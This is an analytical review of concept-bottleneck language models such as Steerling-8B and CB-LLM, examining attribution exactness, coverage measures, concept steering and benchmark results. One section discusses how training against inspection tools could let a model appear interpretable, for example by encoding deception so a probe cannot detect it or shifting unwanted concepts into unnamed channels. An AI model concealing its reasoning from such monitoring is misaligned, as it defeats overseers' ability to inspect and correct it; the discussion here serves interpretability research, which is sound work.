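The Guide Labs team illustrates the method with an instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B. A user asks whether to put all her savings into one stock, and the model advises her to diversify. For one chunk of the reply, the leading concepts are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064).

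The listed concepts suit the subject, but their numbers are small. If the numbers are sums of logit contributions, as the formula implies, then even "Risk and Danger" raised the odds of the chunk's words by less than 2% in total. If they are shares of the whole, the five concepts together account for about 5%. Either way, the list leaves out most of what produced the chunk. The concept names are also ambiguous, since "Small Number Representations" might reflect the words "one stock" in the question or the numbered points in the reply.

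The reply also mistakenly describes the danger of holding a single stock as "systemic risk", which is the risk that the whole financial system will fail. A concept for risk could raise the logits of both the right term and the wrong one, so a high value for "Risk and Danger" does not reveal the error.

The program shows similar passages from the training data alongside the concepts. To find them, it averages the model's internal vectors over the chunk, uses a small network to map the result into the vector space of another embedding model, and searches about 11 billion stored chunks for the nearest ones. The three passages for the savings reply each have a similarity of 0.96, and one is about the risk of missing a good moment to enter the market. Guide Labs wrote in its release post that the model could trace its output to the training data that "drove" it, but the technical report says that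 the search measures similarity, not influence.

### What CB-LLM's colours show

Sun and colleagues colour text according to their model's concept values. White means neutral, green positive and red negative, so "zero complaints" ends in green and "terrible" is red. Their chatbot also marks words such as "kill" in red when it detects a harmful request.

These colours show what the units detected in text the model had already processed, not why the model would generate a particular word. CB-LLM generates text from left to right, so the concept values at "terrible" contribute to the logits for the next word. To explain why a model produced "terrible", a reader would need the values at the previous position, where the sentiment units may still have been neutral.

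A reader would also need the weights. Sun and colleagues show these separately, listing the ten tokens with the largest weights for each unit, and the tokens match the units' names well. But they left out tokens they did not consider meaningful, so the lists don't show whether a unit also strongly favours punctuation or common words such as "the".

### What is exact about the explanation

Guide Labs calls its attributions exact, and for the last linear step they are. However, this kind of exactness is easy to get, because the hidden state h of any ordinary language model can be written as h = av + (h − av) for any vector v and any number a. The contributions of the two parts add up exactly to every logit, even if v is random. A concept layer is useful only if training has made the vectors match their names and account for much of the prediction.

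An exact explanation is also not the only possible one. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) criticizes sparse autoencoders because a model's activations can be split into directions in infinitely many ways, with no way to tell which is right. But Steerling-8B has 33,732 named vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so different sets of concept values can add up to the same vector. In the passage about the goddess Inanna, "Mythological narratives" might contribute most in one set and "Divine Feminine Figures" in another. The concept labels influence which set the model uses. The Guide Labs team argues that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations comparable across training runs. The list does ensure that two runs use the same names, but the same concept could still contribute different amounts in each run.

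A more practical problem is that probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Suppose "risk" and "ruin" are the only candidates for the next word:

| Contribution to the logit | risk | ruin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Logit | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If the model produces "risk", the attribution ranks "Risk and Danger" far ahead, even though that concept raised both words almost equally and the investing concept accounts for most of the lead of "risk" over the other word. A concept that added 2.0 to every token's logit would rank first in every chunk without changing any probabilities.

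One remedy is to subtract the concept's average effect on all tokens, weighted by their probabilities p_v:

k_i (K_i · W_y − Σ_v p_v K_i · W_v)

In the example, this gives 0.03 for "Risk and Danger" and 0.22 for "Investing and Capital Markets". A concept that raises all tokens equally gets zero. The chunk formula in the technical report does not correct for this, so its rankings can favour concepts that raise many tokens.

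Finally, the explanation doesn't cover how the transformer computed the concept values. "Risk and Danger" may be high because the question mentions savings, because financial advice usually includes a warning, or for a less obvious reason. Steerling-8B partly addresses this with a separate calculation that estimates how much each word of the prompt affected a logit compared with a blank in its place. This links the prompt to the output but doesn't show what happens in the 32 layers in between.

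### Five conditions for an interpretable model

The Guide Labs team defines inherent interpretability through five conditions. Three concern causal faithfulness, which is whether the explanation correctly describes the model's computation. The other two concern semantic faithfulness, which is whether the explanation means what a reader takes it to mean.

| Condition | Type | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
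| Nativeness | Causal | The concept values are part of the computation that produces the logits |
| Agreement | Causal | The explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how an edit will change a logit |
| Validity | Causal | The edit leaves the model in a kind of state that training covered |
| Interpretation | Semantic | The concept's name and description fit what the unit represents |
| Coverage | Semantic | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

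A "sports" unit that also encodes gender can meet all the causal conditions and still fail on interpretation, because its label describes only part of what it encodes. If the residual contributes nearly all of a model's output, the model's explanations fail on coverage because the named concepts account for little of that output, even though the contributions sum to it exactly.

Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition without error when the edit is in the concept layer and the residual stays fixed. But a version with random concept values would also meet it, because an edit's effect depends only on the concept's vector and the output layer. Nativeness is debatable because the concept values enter the sum that produces the logits, but the residual cancels them out unless someone makes an edit.

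Validity is harder to judge. The Guide Labs team requires concept edits to stay within the range of values seen in training, and setting "Dessert" to 0 meets that requirement. But doing so in the middle of a cake recipe, while the residual and the unknown concepts still reflect the recipe, may create a combination that the output layer never received in training.

Even random values can pass the agreement test, so the case for Steerling-8B's explanations depends heavily on interpretation and coverage. The definition doesn't specify the share required for coverage, so whether a model counts as inherently interpretable depends on the threshold someone chooses.

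Sun and colleagues tested the explanations of their text classifier, CB-LLM, in two ways. In one test, crowd workers compared the concepts that contributed most to a prediction with those from an earlier approach, and preferred CB-LLM's in half the cases. This shows that the explanations sound reasonable, but the workers could not check whether the model had relied on those concepts.

The other test is more informative because it changed the model. When the team switched off the unit for "Overpriced", the model's classification of 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, clearly expressed the concept. For "Unappetizing food", the figure was 313 of 370, or 85%. The units therefore mostly affected the reviews that their names suggest. In the remaining reviews, either the unit had responded to something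 else or the separate model had missed the complaint. It would help to know how many of the other negative reviews also complained about prices, since a high share would make the 79% less impressive.

### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

The Guide Labs team measures coverage with a figure it calls concept contribution. For a token y, it is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

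where k̂ is the named part of the hidden state, û the unknown part and ε the residual. The average over held-out text was 0.851 at the end of pretraining and 0.876 after mid-training.

The 87.6% figure counts unknown concepts as well as named ones, so it does not show how much of the output the named concepts explain. In the earlier example with "goal", "market" and "the", the logit of "the" received nothing from the named concepts, 1.5 from the unknown concepts and 0.4 from the residual. The concept contribution for "the" is therefore 1.5 / 1.9, or 79%, all of it from unknown concepts. The unknown part can easily be large because the reconstruction loss trains it to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out.

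The absolute values can also inflate the figure. If the named part adds 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives 10 / 11, or 91%. But the named and unknown parts cancel, so the logit is the same as it would be with the residual alone. The Guide Labs team notes that a model without a residual scores 1.0 by construction, which does not indicate better concepts.

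Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and reports only a small loss of performance on several standard benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the share because it tests the model without the residual. It suggests that the named and unknown concepts together carry most of the information those benchmarks need. Measuring how much the named concepts carry on their own would require removing the unknown ones too.

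### Whether concepts favour the right words

The main measure of interpretability is known concept alignment, a rating from 1 to 5 also used to compare teacher-forcing schedules. Mistral Small rates how well a concept's name and description fit the tokens that the concept's vector K_c raises most, those with the highest K_c · W_y. A rating of 3 means that some tokens fit but a significant number are off topic, and 4 means that most fit, with minor noise. Steerling-8B averages 3.77 over a random sample of concepts, so a typical concept favours mostly suitable words. Mistral Small also wrote the names and descriptions, which may have inflated its ratings.

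The Guide Labs team stresses that no training loss directly rewards this match. That is true of pretraining, but during the four steering phases of mid-training, the program added a concept's vector to the hidden state and applied a further loss:

L_express = −ln Σ_y p(y), summed over the concept's lifted words

The loss is 1.6 if the lifted words for "Dessert" have a combined probability of 20%, and 0.5 if they have 60%. This rewards the model for linking a concept's vector to its characteristic words, which is close to what the alignment score measures. The score of 3.73 from before these phases is therefore better evidence, and it is almost as high.

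A concept's contribution to a token is the product of the concept's value and its effect on that token, so the concept's name has to fit both. Alignment measures only whether the name fits the effect. A "Dessert" unit could make "cake" and "chocolate" more likely and still activate in texts about weddings. Its alignment score would be high, but a reader who saw "Dessert" at the top of an explanation would be misled about what the model had recognized.

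### Naming the unknown concepts

The 101,196 unknown concepts have no names when training ends. To find out what one stands for, Guide Labs again lists the tokens that its vector raises most. If those tokens share a recognizable theme, the theme becomes the label.

Some of the concepts are very specific. One makes British spellings more likely, and another does the same for the word for "you" in six languages. The model also separated numbers written as words from those written as digits, and it has concepts for typing errors and for broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text's encoding. Few people compiling a list of topics would have thought of these, so the unnamed channel seems to find patterns that Atlas missed.

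It is less certain how many of the 101,196 are as clear as these. Guide Labs calculated a coherence score from the model's own vectors, and the scores centre on 0.20 to 0.30 for the unknown concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model given the tokens and labels rated both groups similarly for crispness, at around 7 to 8 out of 10. But as with the Atlas names, a language model may give a high rating to a loose collection of words because its label is neat.

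Guide Labs contrasts its concepts with random neuron directions from three other open models, and the top tokens for those directions show no clear pattern. The comparison is weak because single neurons in ordinary models are known to be hard to interpret. Researchers use sparse autoencoders for that reason, and features from one would have been a fairer test. A map of the concept vectors also shows the named and unknown ones in separate regions. Guide Labs takes this as a sign that the two groups differ in structure, but they could be separate only because the unknown vectors are all combinations of the same 256 rows.

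Labels for unknown concepts have the same weakness as labels for sparse autoencoder features, because someone attaches them after training. They are also based only on the words a concept promotes, with no check on when it is active. Some unknown concepts overlap with other concepts. The concept for "you" resembles "Second-Person Address" from the savings example, and the one for numbers written as words resembles "Small Number Representations". If two concepts both promote "you", the contribution of either one alone understates how much the model relied on the idea.

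### Could the model only look interpretable?

Soon after the release, a writer on LessWrong, a forum read by many people who work on AI safety, questioned Guide Labs' claim to have built an interpretable model. The writer understood Steerling-8B as a diffusion model with something like a sparse autoencoder before the output layer, and a loss that matches the autoencoder's activations to labelled concepts. To the writer, this seemed like an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. The writer worried that the model could appear interpretable even if the concepts in its explanations had no causal effect on its decisions.

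If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may encode deception in a form that the probe can't detect. After such training, the probe's output is no longer good evidence of what the model is doing.

Steerling-8B's concept loss trains the model to identify concepts present in the text and doesn't reward it for omitting any, but it doesn't require the model to use those concepts to generate text. A concept unit could match its labels perfectly while the next word depends on something else. CB-LLM came close to this when trained without its adversarial loss, as its units were accurate but had little control over the text.

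Unlike a probe, a concept in Steerling-8B lies on the path to the output. Its contribution to a logit is how much the logit would fall if someone removed the concept and left everything else in place. The explanation therefore can't attribute an effect on the logit to a concept if removing the concept would not have that effect.

This reply answers the objection for the last step of the computation, but it has two limits. One is that the unedited model would produce the same text without its concept layer, because the residual restores the hidden state, so the layer's position doesn't prove that the model relies on its concepts. The benchmark test without the residual is better evidence, but it doesn't separate named concepts from unknown ones.

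The other limit is that the model's "decisions", such as recommending one course of action over another, are made largely in the transformer, before the concept layer. Suppose training had biased a model towards a particular company's shares. An explanation of its advice might list "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", and both contributions would be correct, but the bias would be visible only if a concept existed for it and that concept carried it to the output.

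The objection would become much stronger if developers rewarded or penalized particular concept values. The Guide Labs team suggests something close to this as future work, with training objectives that target "which concepts it uses to decide". A model trained this way could lower the value of an unwanted concept and move the same information into the unknown concepts or the residual, and its explanations would still add up exactly.

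## How concept values are changed during generation

To steer a concept-bottleneck model, a user must choose a new value for a concept and where in the model to apply it. The output layer can be used to calculate how an edit changes the logits at one position, but this calculation doesn't show which values the model has learned to work with or whether a whole text generated under the edit will make sense. CB-LLM and Steerling-8B approach steering quite differently.

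### Fixed values in CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues steer CB-LLM by overwriting its concept units. To get sports news, they set "sport" to 100 and the other three units to 0, and keep these values at every position while the model writes 100 tokens. They give it no prompt, because a prompt could also influence the topic. In the chatbot, which always has a prompt, users change only the two units that control the answer, not the two that detect harmful questions.

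The new values go straight to the output layer. At the next position, the transformer receives the words the model has just written but not the value 100. The edit therefore adds the same amount to the logit of "goal" at every position, whether a noun or a comma should come next, and the unnamed channel has to keep the sentence grammatical.

It is unclear whether training ever produced values near 100. ReLU allows them, but Sun and colleagues don't compare 100 with the values the units take on real articles. Raising "sport" that high would barely reduce the concept loss, which is already about 0.0001 when "sport" is 10 and the other units are 0. However, higher values allow smaller output weights, which would reduce the penalty on those weights.

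If the "sport" unit is usually about 5 in sports articles, setting it to 100 makes its contributions to the logits 20 times as large as normal. With a weight of 0.5 for "goal" and 0.4 for "match", the edit would add 50 to one logit and 40 to the other. This would multiply the odds of "goal" against "match" by about 22,000, and the model would write little except "goal". CB-LLM still writes recognizable sports news at this setting, so its weights are probably much smaller, but 100 is still not a normal value. In its technical report on Steerling-8B, Guide Labs counts a concept edit as valid only if it stays within the values that the model met in training. A simple way to meet this condition in CB-LLM would be to steer with each unit's average value on real texts of its class. CB-pLM largely avoids the problem because its concept values run from 0 to 1 and its output layer learned from true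 values in that range.

### Injecting a direction into Steerling-8B

Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B towards a concept by changing the hidden state inside the transformer, before it reaches the concept layer. This is called injection. The program scales the concept's vector K_c to length 1 and adds it to the hidden state at every blank position t, in every layer l from a chosen layer L onward:

e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖

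h_t^(l) ← h_t^(l) + γ e_c, for l ≥ L

The number γ sets the steering strength. To steer towards several concepts, the program adds their vectors and scales the sum to length 1. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, each concept gets about 71% of the strength it would have had alone.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post on the Guide Labs website, explains that limiting injection to blank positions makes it fade as the model fills them in. In a block of 64 blanks, the first pass changes all 64 positions, but once the model has filled 48, only 16 still receive the injection. The words already in place then keep the rest of the block on topic. Nguyen demonstrates this with a prompt that introduces a list of things to know before starting. Without injection, the model continues with advice on installing computer games. Nguyen steers the continuation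 to five other subjects by injecting a different concept each time.

The same γ can have very different effects because some concept vectors match the output layer's rows much better than others. The Guide Labs team therefore sets γ separately for each concept, so that the largest shift in any token's logit equals a fixed target τ:

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

If τ is 4 and one unit of the "Dessert" direction raises its strongest token by 0.5, γ is 8. For a concept whose direction raises its strongest token by 2, γ is 2. Setting γ this way saves users from tuning every concept by hand, but it makes γ depend on a single token. A concept with one strongly matching word gets a low γ even if the injection hardly affects its other words.

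The program adds the direction in every layer from L onward, but the calibration assumes a single addition just before the output layer. If L were the 25th of the 32 layers, the program would add the direction eight times, and the largest shift would be 8τ even if the layers passed every addition on unchanged.

Later layers don't pass an injection on unchanged, because they are nonlinear. For example, if a step subtracts 2 from its input and replaces negative results with zero, adding 1 to an input of 3 raises the result from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an input of 0 changes nothing. The effect of an injection likewise depends on what the hidden state already contains. It can also spread to other positions, since each position in a block has access to the rest. Nguyen argues that the linear link from concepts to logits gives interventions "predictable effects". This is true of edits to the concept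 layer, but the effect of an injection in an earlier layer can only be calculated by running the model.

Injecting a concept into the hidden state lets the remaining layers adapt it to its context. An edit in the concept layer adds the same amount to the logit of "cake" at every position, whereas after an injection the transformer can favour "cake" where a noun fits and "sweet" where an adjective does. An edit to a concept's value also disappears if the program recomputes the residual afterwards, but an injection changes the hidden state itself, so the recomputed residual preserves the change.

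### Suppressing a concept

Nguyen's post describes suppressing a concept by editing the concept layer, which removes the concept's contribution before it reaches the output. In the post's example, a tenant asks for advice about a landlord who won't return a deposit, and the aim is to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law. Setting the concept's unit to zero removes only that unit's contribution. The transformer still processes a prompt about a landlord, and related concepts and the residual can still promote the same words.

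The later technical report describes a stronger method with two parts. One is an injection with a negative γ, which pushes the hidden state away from the concept. The other lowers the logits directly. The simplest way to do this would be to subtract the concept's effect on every token v, multiplied by a strength s:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s (e_c · W_v)

The trouble is that a concept's effect on some tokens is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. Suppose "sports" contributes 1.5 to "goal", −0.5 to "market" and 0 to "the". Subtracting twice these amounts lowers "goal" by 3 but raises "market" by 1, although the user asked for less sport, not for more finance. The Guide Labs team therefore subtracts only the positive effects:

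ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s · ReLU(e_c · W_v)

"Goal" still falls by 3, and the other two logits stay where they were. With starting logits of 1.55, 0.10 and 1.90, as in the earlier example with these three words, the probabilities are:

| | goal | market | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Plain subtraction, s = 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Positive effects only, s = 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
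| Plain subtraction, s = 6 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Positive effects only, s = 6 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At high strength, plain subtraction makes "market" the most likely word only because it is unlike sport. The same effect occurs in the real model with a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Plain subtraction lowered tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" as intended, but it also raised "problem" and "breakpoints", which are unrelated to the request.

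The corrected formula lowers "goal" by the same amount at every position, even in a phrase like "the goal of the new law", because s doesn't depend on whether the sports concept is active there. It also doesn't address the negative injection, which pushes the hidden state away from "sports" and, like plain subtraction, tends to raise the logits of opposed tokens unless the remaining layers counteract this.

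### Training Steerling-8B to respond to injection

Before mid-training, the Guide Labs team tested injection with 72 randomly chosen concepts on a late pretraining checkpoint. The text lost much of its quality, and the units for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero however strong the injection was. These concepts were less common.

A unit can fail to respond to its own concept's vector because the model uses one set of weights to detect a concept in the hidden state and a separate vector, K_c, to represent it in the sum. No pretraining loss directly requires the two to match. For example, if a unit responded only to the first entry of a two-entry hidden state and its vector were (0, 1), adding that vector just before the concept layer would not activate the unit at any strength. The injection could still change the text, because the residual would pass the new direction on to the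 output layer, but the concept attribution would then assign the change to the residual or to other concepts instead of the injected one.

The team attributes both problems to the absence of injections during pretraining. Nguyen had written a few months earlier that injecting only at blank positions matched the training distribution. The positions did match, since the model had always made its predictions at blanks, but the altered hidden states did not.

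The team addressed this by including injection in mid-training. Pretraining labels cover whole chunks, so they don't show where a concept should appear. For mid-training, the team therefore used a set of about 400 million individually labeled tokens. For example, in a sentence about investors who should diversify their portfolios, some words have one label, such as "Investing" or "Risk", some have several, and others have none. After a 100-step warm-up, the model went through this set four times, in four phases of 90 steps each, for a total of about 1.6 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of mid-training.

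During these phases, the program injected a concept's direction at blank positions whose missing token had that concept's label. Two losses then applied at these positions. The respond loss trains the concept unit to become active:

L_respond = −average of ln k_c,t

where k_c,t is the value of concept c at position t. It is 3.9 if the unit stays at 0.02 and 0.1 if the unit reaches 0.9. This alone would not ensure a change in the text, because a fully active concept may still favour filler words. The express loss therefore rewards the model for giving a high probability to the concept's lifted words.

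The program added both losses to the usual text loss with equal weight and switched off the other concept losses. The text loss matters because the express loss depends only on the combined probability of the lifted words, so a model could bring that loss to zero by writing "stock" at every position labelled "Investing".

The team stopped after four phases because both losses had levelled off. In a shorter trial run, the injected concept became active after a single injection step with γ = 1, and the steering scores improved. However, the training phases injected a concept only where it belonged, whereas a user's injection applies to every blank, including those that should become "the" or a comma. The model was therefore not trained to ignore an injection where the concept doesn't fit, which may be one reason steering still harms the text.

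### Choosing values for several attributes at once

The steering phases adapted the model to the edits. Bing and Shao instead studied how to choose edits that suit the model as it is, using requests for several attributes at once. Their main dataset consists of restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, tense and cuisine (one of five). These attributes form 40 combinations, and they kept some out of training to test whether the models could combine familiar attributes in new ways.

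Their generator represents each attribute with 32 numbers instead of one unit. During training, an encoder computes these numbers from a real review, a classifier for each attribute checks that they reveal the correct label, and a further network uses them to rescale and shift the hidden state in the generator's layers. The full set of 128 numbers is called the concept code. A user who requests a negative review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense has no review to encode, so the code has to come from somewhere else. Bing and Shao compared three sources:

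- **Classifier inversion** searches for a code to which the model's own classifiers assign the requested labels.
- **Reference encoding** takes a real review that already has the requested attributes and runs it through the encoder.
- **A label-conditioned prior** is a small network, trained after the main model, that predicts the average code of reviews with the requested labels.

Inversion found codes that the classifiers scored as matching the target, but the text generated from them missed it. To see how this can happen, suppose a code has only two numbers and positive reviews have codes near (2, 3). The sentiment classifier uses only the first number, while the generator needs both. A search that starts at (1, 0) raises the first number because that makes the classifier more certain, and leaves the second at 0 because changing it doesn't affect the classifier. The search may end at (6,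 0), which the classifier rates as more clearly positive than any real review. But the generator was never trained on codes like this, so the text it produces may not be positive.

Measurements inside the models support this account. In the version built on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the inverted code changed the hidden state by 3.3 times the state's own size in the first layer and by 85 times in the last. On average, this change was about 40 times what a reference code caused. When Bing and Shao penalized the search for moving away from the codes of real reviews, accuracy on combinations included in training rose from 41% to 53% with Llama and from 43% to 58% with GPT-2. Longer searches without the penalty stayed within five points of chance. Distance from real codes therefore caused part of the failure, but not all of it, since the prior reached 82% and 68% on the same combinations.

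The fairest comparison of the three sources comes from models trained on half of the combinations. The table shows how often an external classifier found the requested attributes in reviews for the other half, averaged over the four attributes. Guessing would give an average of 42.5%.

| Model | Inversion | Reference text | Label-conditioned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 48.5% | 49.5% | 55.9% |
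| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 50.8% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 52.8% | 62.0% | 60.5% |

Inversion's apparent advantage over chance here is probably misleading. On the half used in training, the same three models scored only 40.1%, 34.5% and 34.8%, so the average over both halves is close to 42.5%. This would happen if the classifier gave much the same answers to any garbled text, and those answers happened to be right more often for the held-out half. Bing and Shao found a clear case of this in another test, with a single held-out combination. Garbled text from the Llama model scored 64% because the classifier tended to label it negative, male and present tense, which were three of the four requested attributes.

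The results were clearer when a language model judged 20 GPT-2 texts from each source. It rated none of the inverted texts as a fluent review. Nine were loops or jumbles of words, and the other eleven were grammatical but off topic, like fragments of city news. It rated 16 of the texts from reference codes and all 20 from the prior as fluent.

The prior usually does better than a real review because a review's code also reflects its wording and style. In the medium-sized GPT-2 model, the numbers in the code varied more between reviews with the same attributes (a standard deviation of 0.43) than between the averages of different attribute combinations (0.33). Averaging the codes of many reviews with the same attributes removes most of the variation between them. With the smallest GPT-2, the code of one reference review gave 61.5% accuracy on familiar combinations, and the average code of 256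 reviews gave 68.1%, about the same as the prior's 67.7%. The prior also works for combinations with no example reviews.

However, with the medium-sized GPT-2, the prior reached only 61.5% on the single held-out combination, compared with 68.7% for the strongest published method using the same model. The study is more useful as a warning about how to choose concept values than as evidence for this generator.

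The warning applies less directly to CB-LLM, which has one number per concept and only a linear layer after it, so no later layers can amplify an unusual value. Bing and Shao compared the two designs on positive and negative Yelp reviews, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Sun and colleagues' own classifier. CB-LLM scored 95.0% with its fixed values, and the prior scored 96.4%. Inversion scored 91.6% despite badly degraded text, but a different sentiment classifier put it at 50%, no better than chance. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to a classifier that labels degraded text as positive by default, but this can't fully explain it, because the classifier also correctly labeled 83% of the texts meant to be negative. Some positive and negative words probably survived in the degraded text.

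A user may not be able to change one attribute and keep the others, even when the code is made from real reviews. Bing and Shao took pairs of reviews that differed in all four attributes and replaced the 32 numbers for one attribute in the first review's code with those from the second. The new text had the intended combination of attributes only 6% of the time with Llama and 5% with Qwen, compared with 2.5% by chance. The numbers for one attribute evidently affect the others, although the training included a loss meant to keep the attributes separate.

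## How well changing concepts controls the text

Researchers test an edit by generating text under it and checking whether the requested concept appears. They also need to check whether the text is still readable and whether a simple prompt would have worked as well. The tests of CB-LLM, CB-pLM and Steerling-8B cover these points unevenly. They also use different scores, so a higher score for one model doesn't mean it offers better control than the others.

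### CB-LLM and the requested class

Sun and colleagues tested their fixed concept values by generating unprompted 100-token samples for every class. They fine-tuned a separate classifier from the small language model RoBERTa to assign each sample to a class. The steerability score is the share of samples that the classifier assigned to the requested class.

Some samples would match the requested class by chance even if the edit had no effect. If each class is requested equally often, the share that matches by chance is 1 divided by the number of classes, regardless of what the model writes. For example, AG News has four classes, so a model that wrote only about sport would match the request in a quarter of its samples.

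| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Without adversarial training | Full CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp Polarity | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The full model scores far above chance on all four datasets. Its raw score is lowest on DBpedia, but after adjusting for chance it does better there than on SST2, where it scores 0.82 and random guessing would score 0.50. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.74 on DBpedia and 0.64 on SST2.

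Sun and colleagues describe the steerability of the version without adversarial training as close to random generation. This is accurate for SST2, but the score is twice the chance level on AG News and three times the chance level on DBpedia. The concept units therefore had some influence even when the unnamed channel could carry the same information, but too little for a user to rely on.

The score doesn't measure the quality of the text. The classifier has to choose a class for every sample, and it may well choose "sport" for a jumble of sports words. Bing and Shao found that badly degraded reviews can score highly on the same kind of test. Sun and colleagues measured the fluency of text that CB-LLM generated without a prompt, but they don't give separate figures for steered and unsteered samples.

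The results also don't include prompting. For the ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3, the steerability entry is just "No". That model has no concept units to set, but a user could start its text with "Sports news:", or a developer could put the class name at the start of every training text. The scores show that the concept units work, but without these comparisons we can't tell whether they work better than the alternatives.

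### Steerling-8B against a prompt

Madsen and colleagues compared steering with prompting. They chose 72 concepts at random and had Steerling-8B continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. For prompting, the team put the concept's name and description before the prompt. A language model then rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept was present, and from 0 to 2 for fluency and coherence. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either score is low.

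| Checkpoint and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

On the pretrained model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting had the higher harmonic mean because its text was much better. Steering lowered quality by 12% compared with no steering, whereas prompting raised it by 43%. The team doesn't explain the rise. Perhaps a neutral opening gives the model little to write about, and the description in the prompt supplies a subject.

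The prompt was not strong either, because Steerling-8B was still a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A name and a description at the top of the page therefore only weakly indicated what should come next.

After mid-training, steering had a harmonic mean of 1.148, almost the same as the 1.156 for prompting the pretrained model. The team reports no prompting result for the mid-trained model. That model would probably respond better to prompts too, because mid-training improved it in general and about 4% of the mid-training data came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The only like-for-like comparison is therefore on the pretrained model, where prompting did better overall.

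The average concept score also hides large differences between concepts, since about a third of the units never responded to injection on the pretrained model. If injecting these concepts also had no effect on the text, the remaining two thirds must have averaged about 1.6 out of 2. A user would then have good control of most concepts and none of the others, and would have to try each one to find out whether it worked.

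Nguyen published an earlier test two days after the model's release, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that steering raises the concept score without a serious loss of quality, but this test did not compare steering with prompting. The unsteered text also scored far higher for quality than in the later test, which suggests that the prompts or the judge's standards differed, so the two tests don't show whether steering improved between February and June.

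### What the steering phases contributed

Mid-training changed many things at once, so the rise from 1.020 to 1.148 doesn't show whether the four steering phases helped. To find out, Madsen and colleagues trained the pretrained model for another 10 billion tokens on a math-heavy mixture, once with the steering phases and once without.

| Model | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
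| Pretrained model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |

Most of the gain in the concept score came without steering phases. Adding them raised the concept score by only another 0.036, but it raised quality, which had barely changed without them, by 0.150. The gain in quality probably comes from the ordinary text loss, which stayed on during the injections and so trained the model to predict normal text from altered hidden states. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, some up and some down.

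The model from the short run with steering phases also wrote better steered text than the finished model, which scored 1.064 for quality after 150 billion tokens. In the full run, the steering phases came near the beginning, before nearly all of the ordinary training, so some of their benefit may have faded. But the two runs used different mixtures of data, and the team did not repeat either one, so the gap could have another cause.

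### AxBench and steering after training

The Guide Labs test follows AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. AxBench works with ordinary models, mainly Google's Gemma 2, and takes its concepts from the features of sparse autoencoders. The model has to answer a general instruction, such as a request for a poem, while working in an unrelated concept. A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

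score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0.

Madsen and colleagues left out AxBench's rating for following instructions, which makes their Guide Labs test easier to pass. If a user asks for a recipe while steering the model towards tenancy law, and the model writes a fluent essay on tenancy law, the answer would get full marks in the Guide Labs test and 0 in AxBench.

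The researchers also calculated their main figure, a harmonic mean, from the average concept and quality scores rather than text by text. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. The harmonic mean for steering, calculated text by text, was 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after. The researchers don't give this stricter figure for prompting.

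For these reasons, Steerling-8B's 1.148 isn't comparable with AxBench scores. Even tests that use AxBench's own data may not be comparable. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares two ways of adapting the smallest Gemma 2 model to each of 500 concepts. A "shift adapter" scored 0.867, and a LoRA fine-tune scored 0.914. The paper warns that these are not leaderboard numbers, because its answers were half as long and responded to different instructions.

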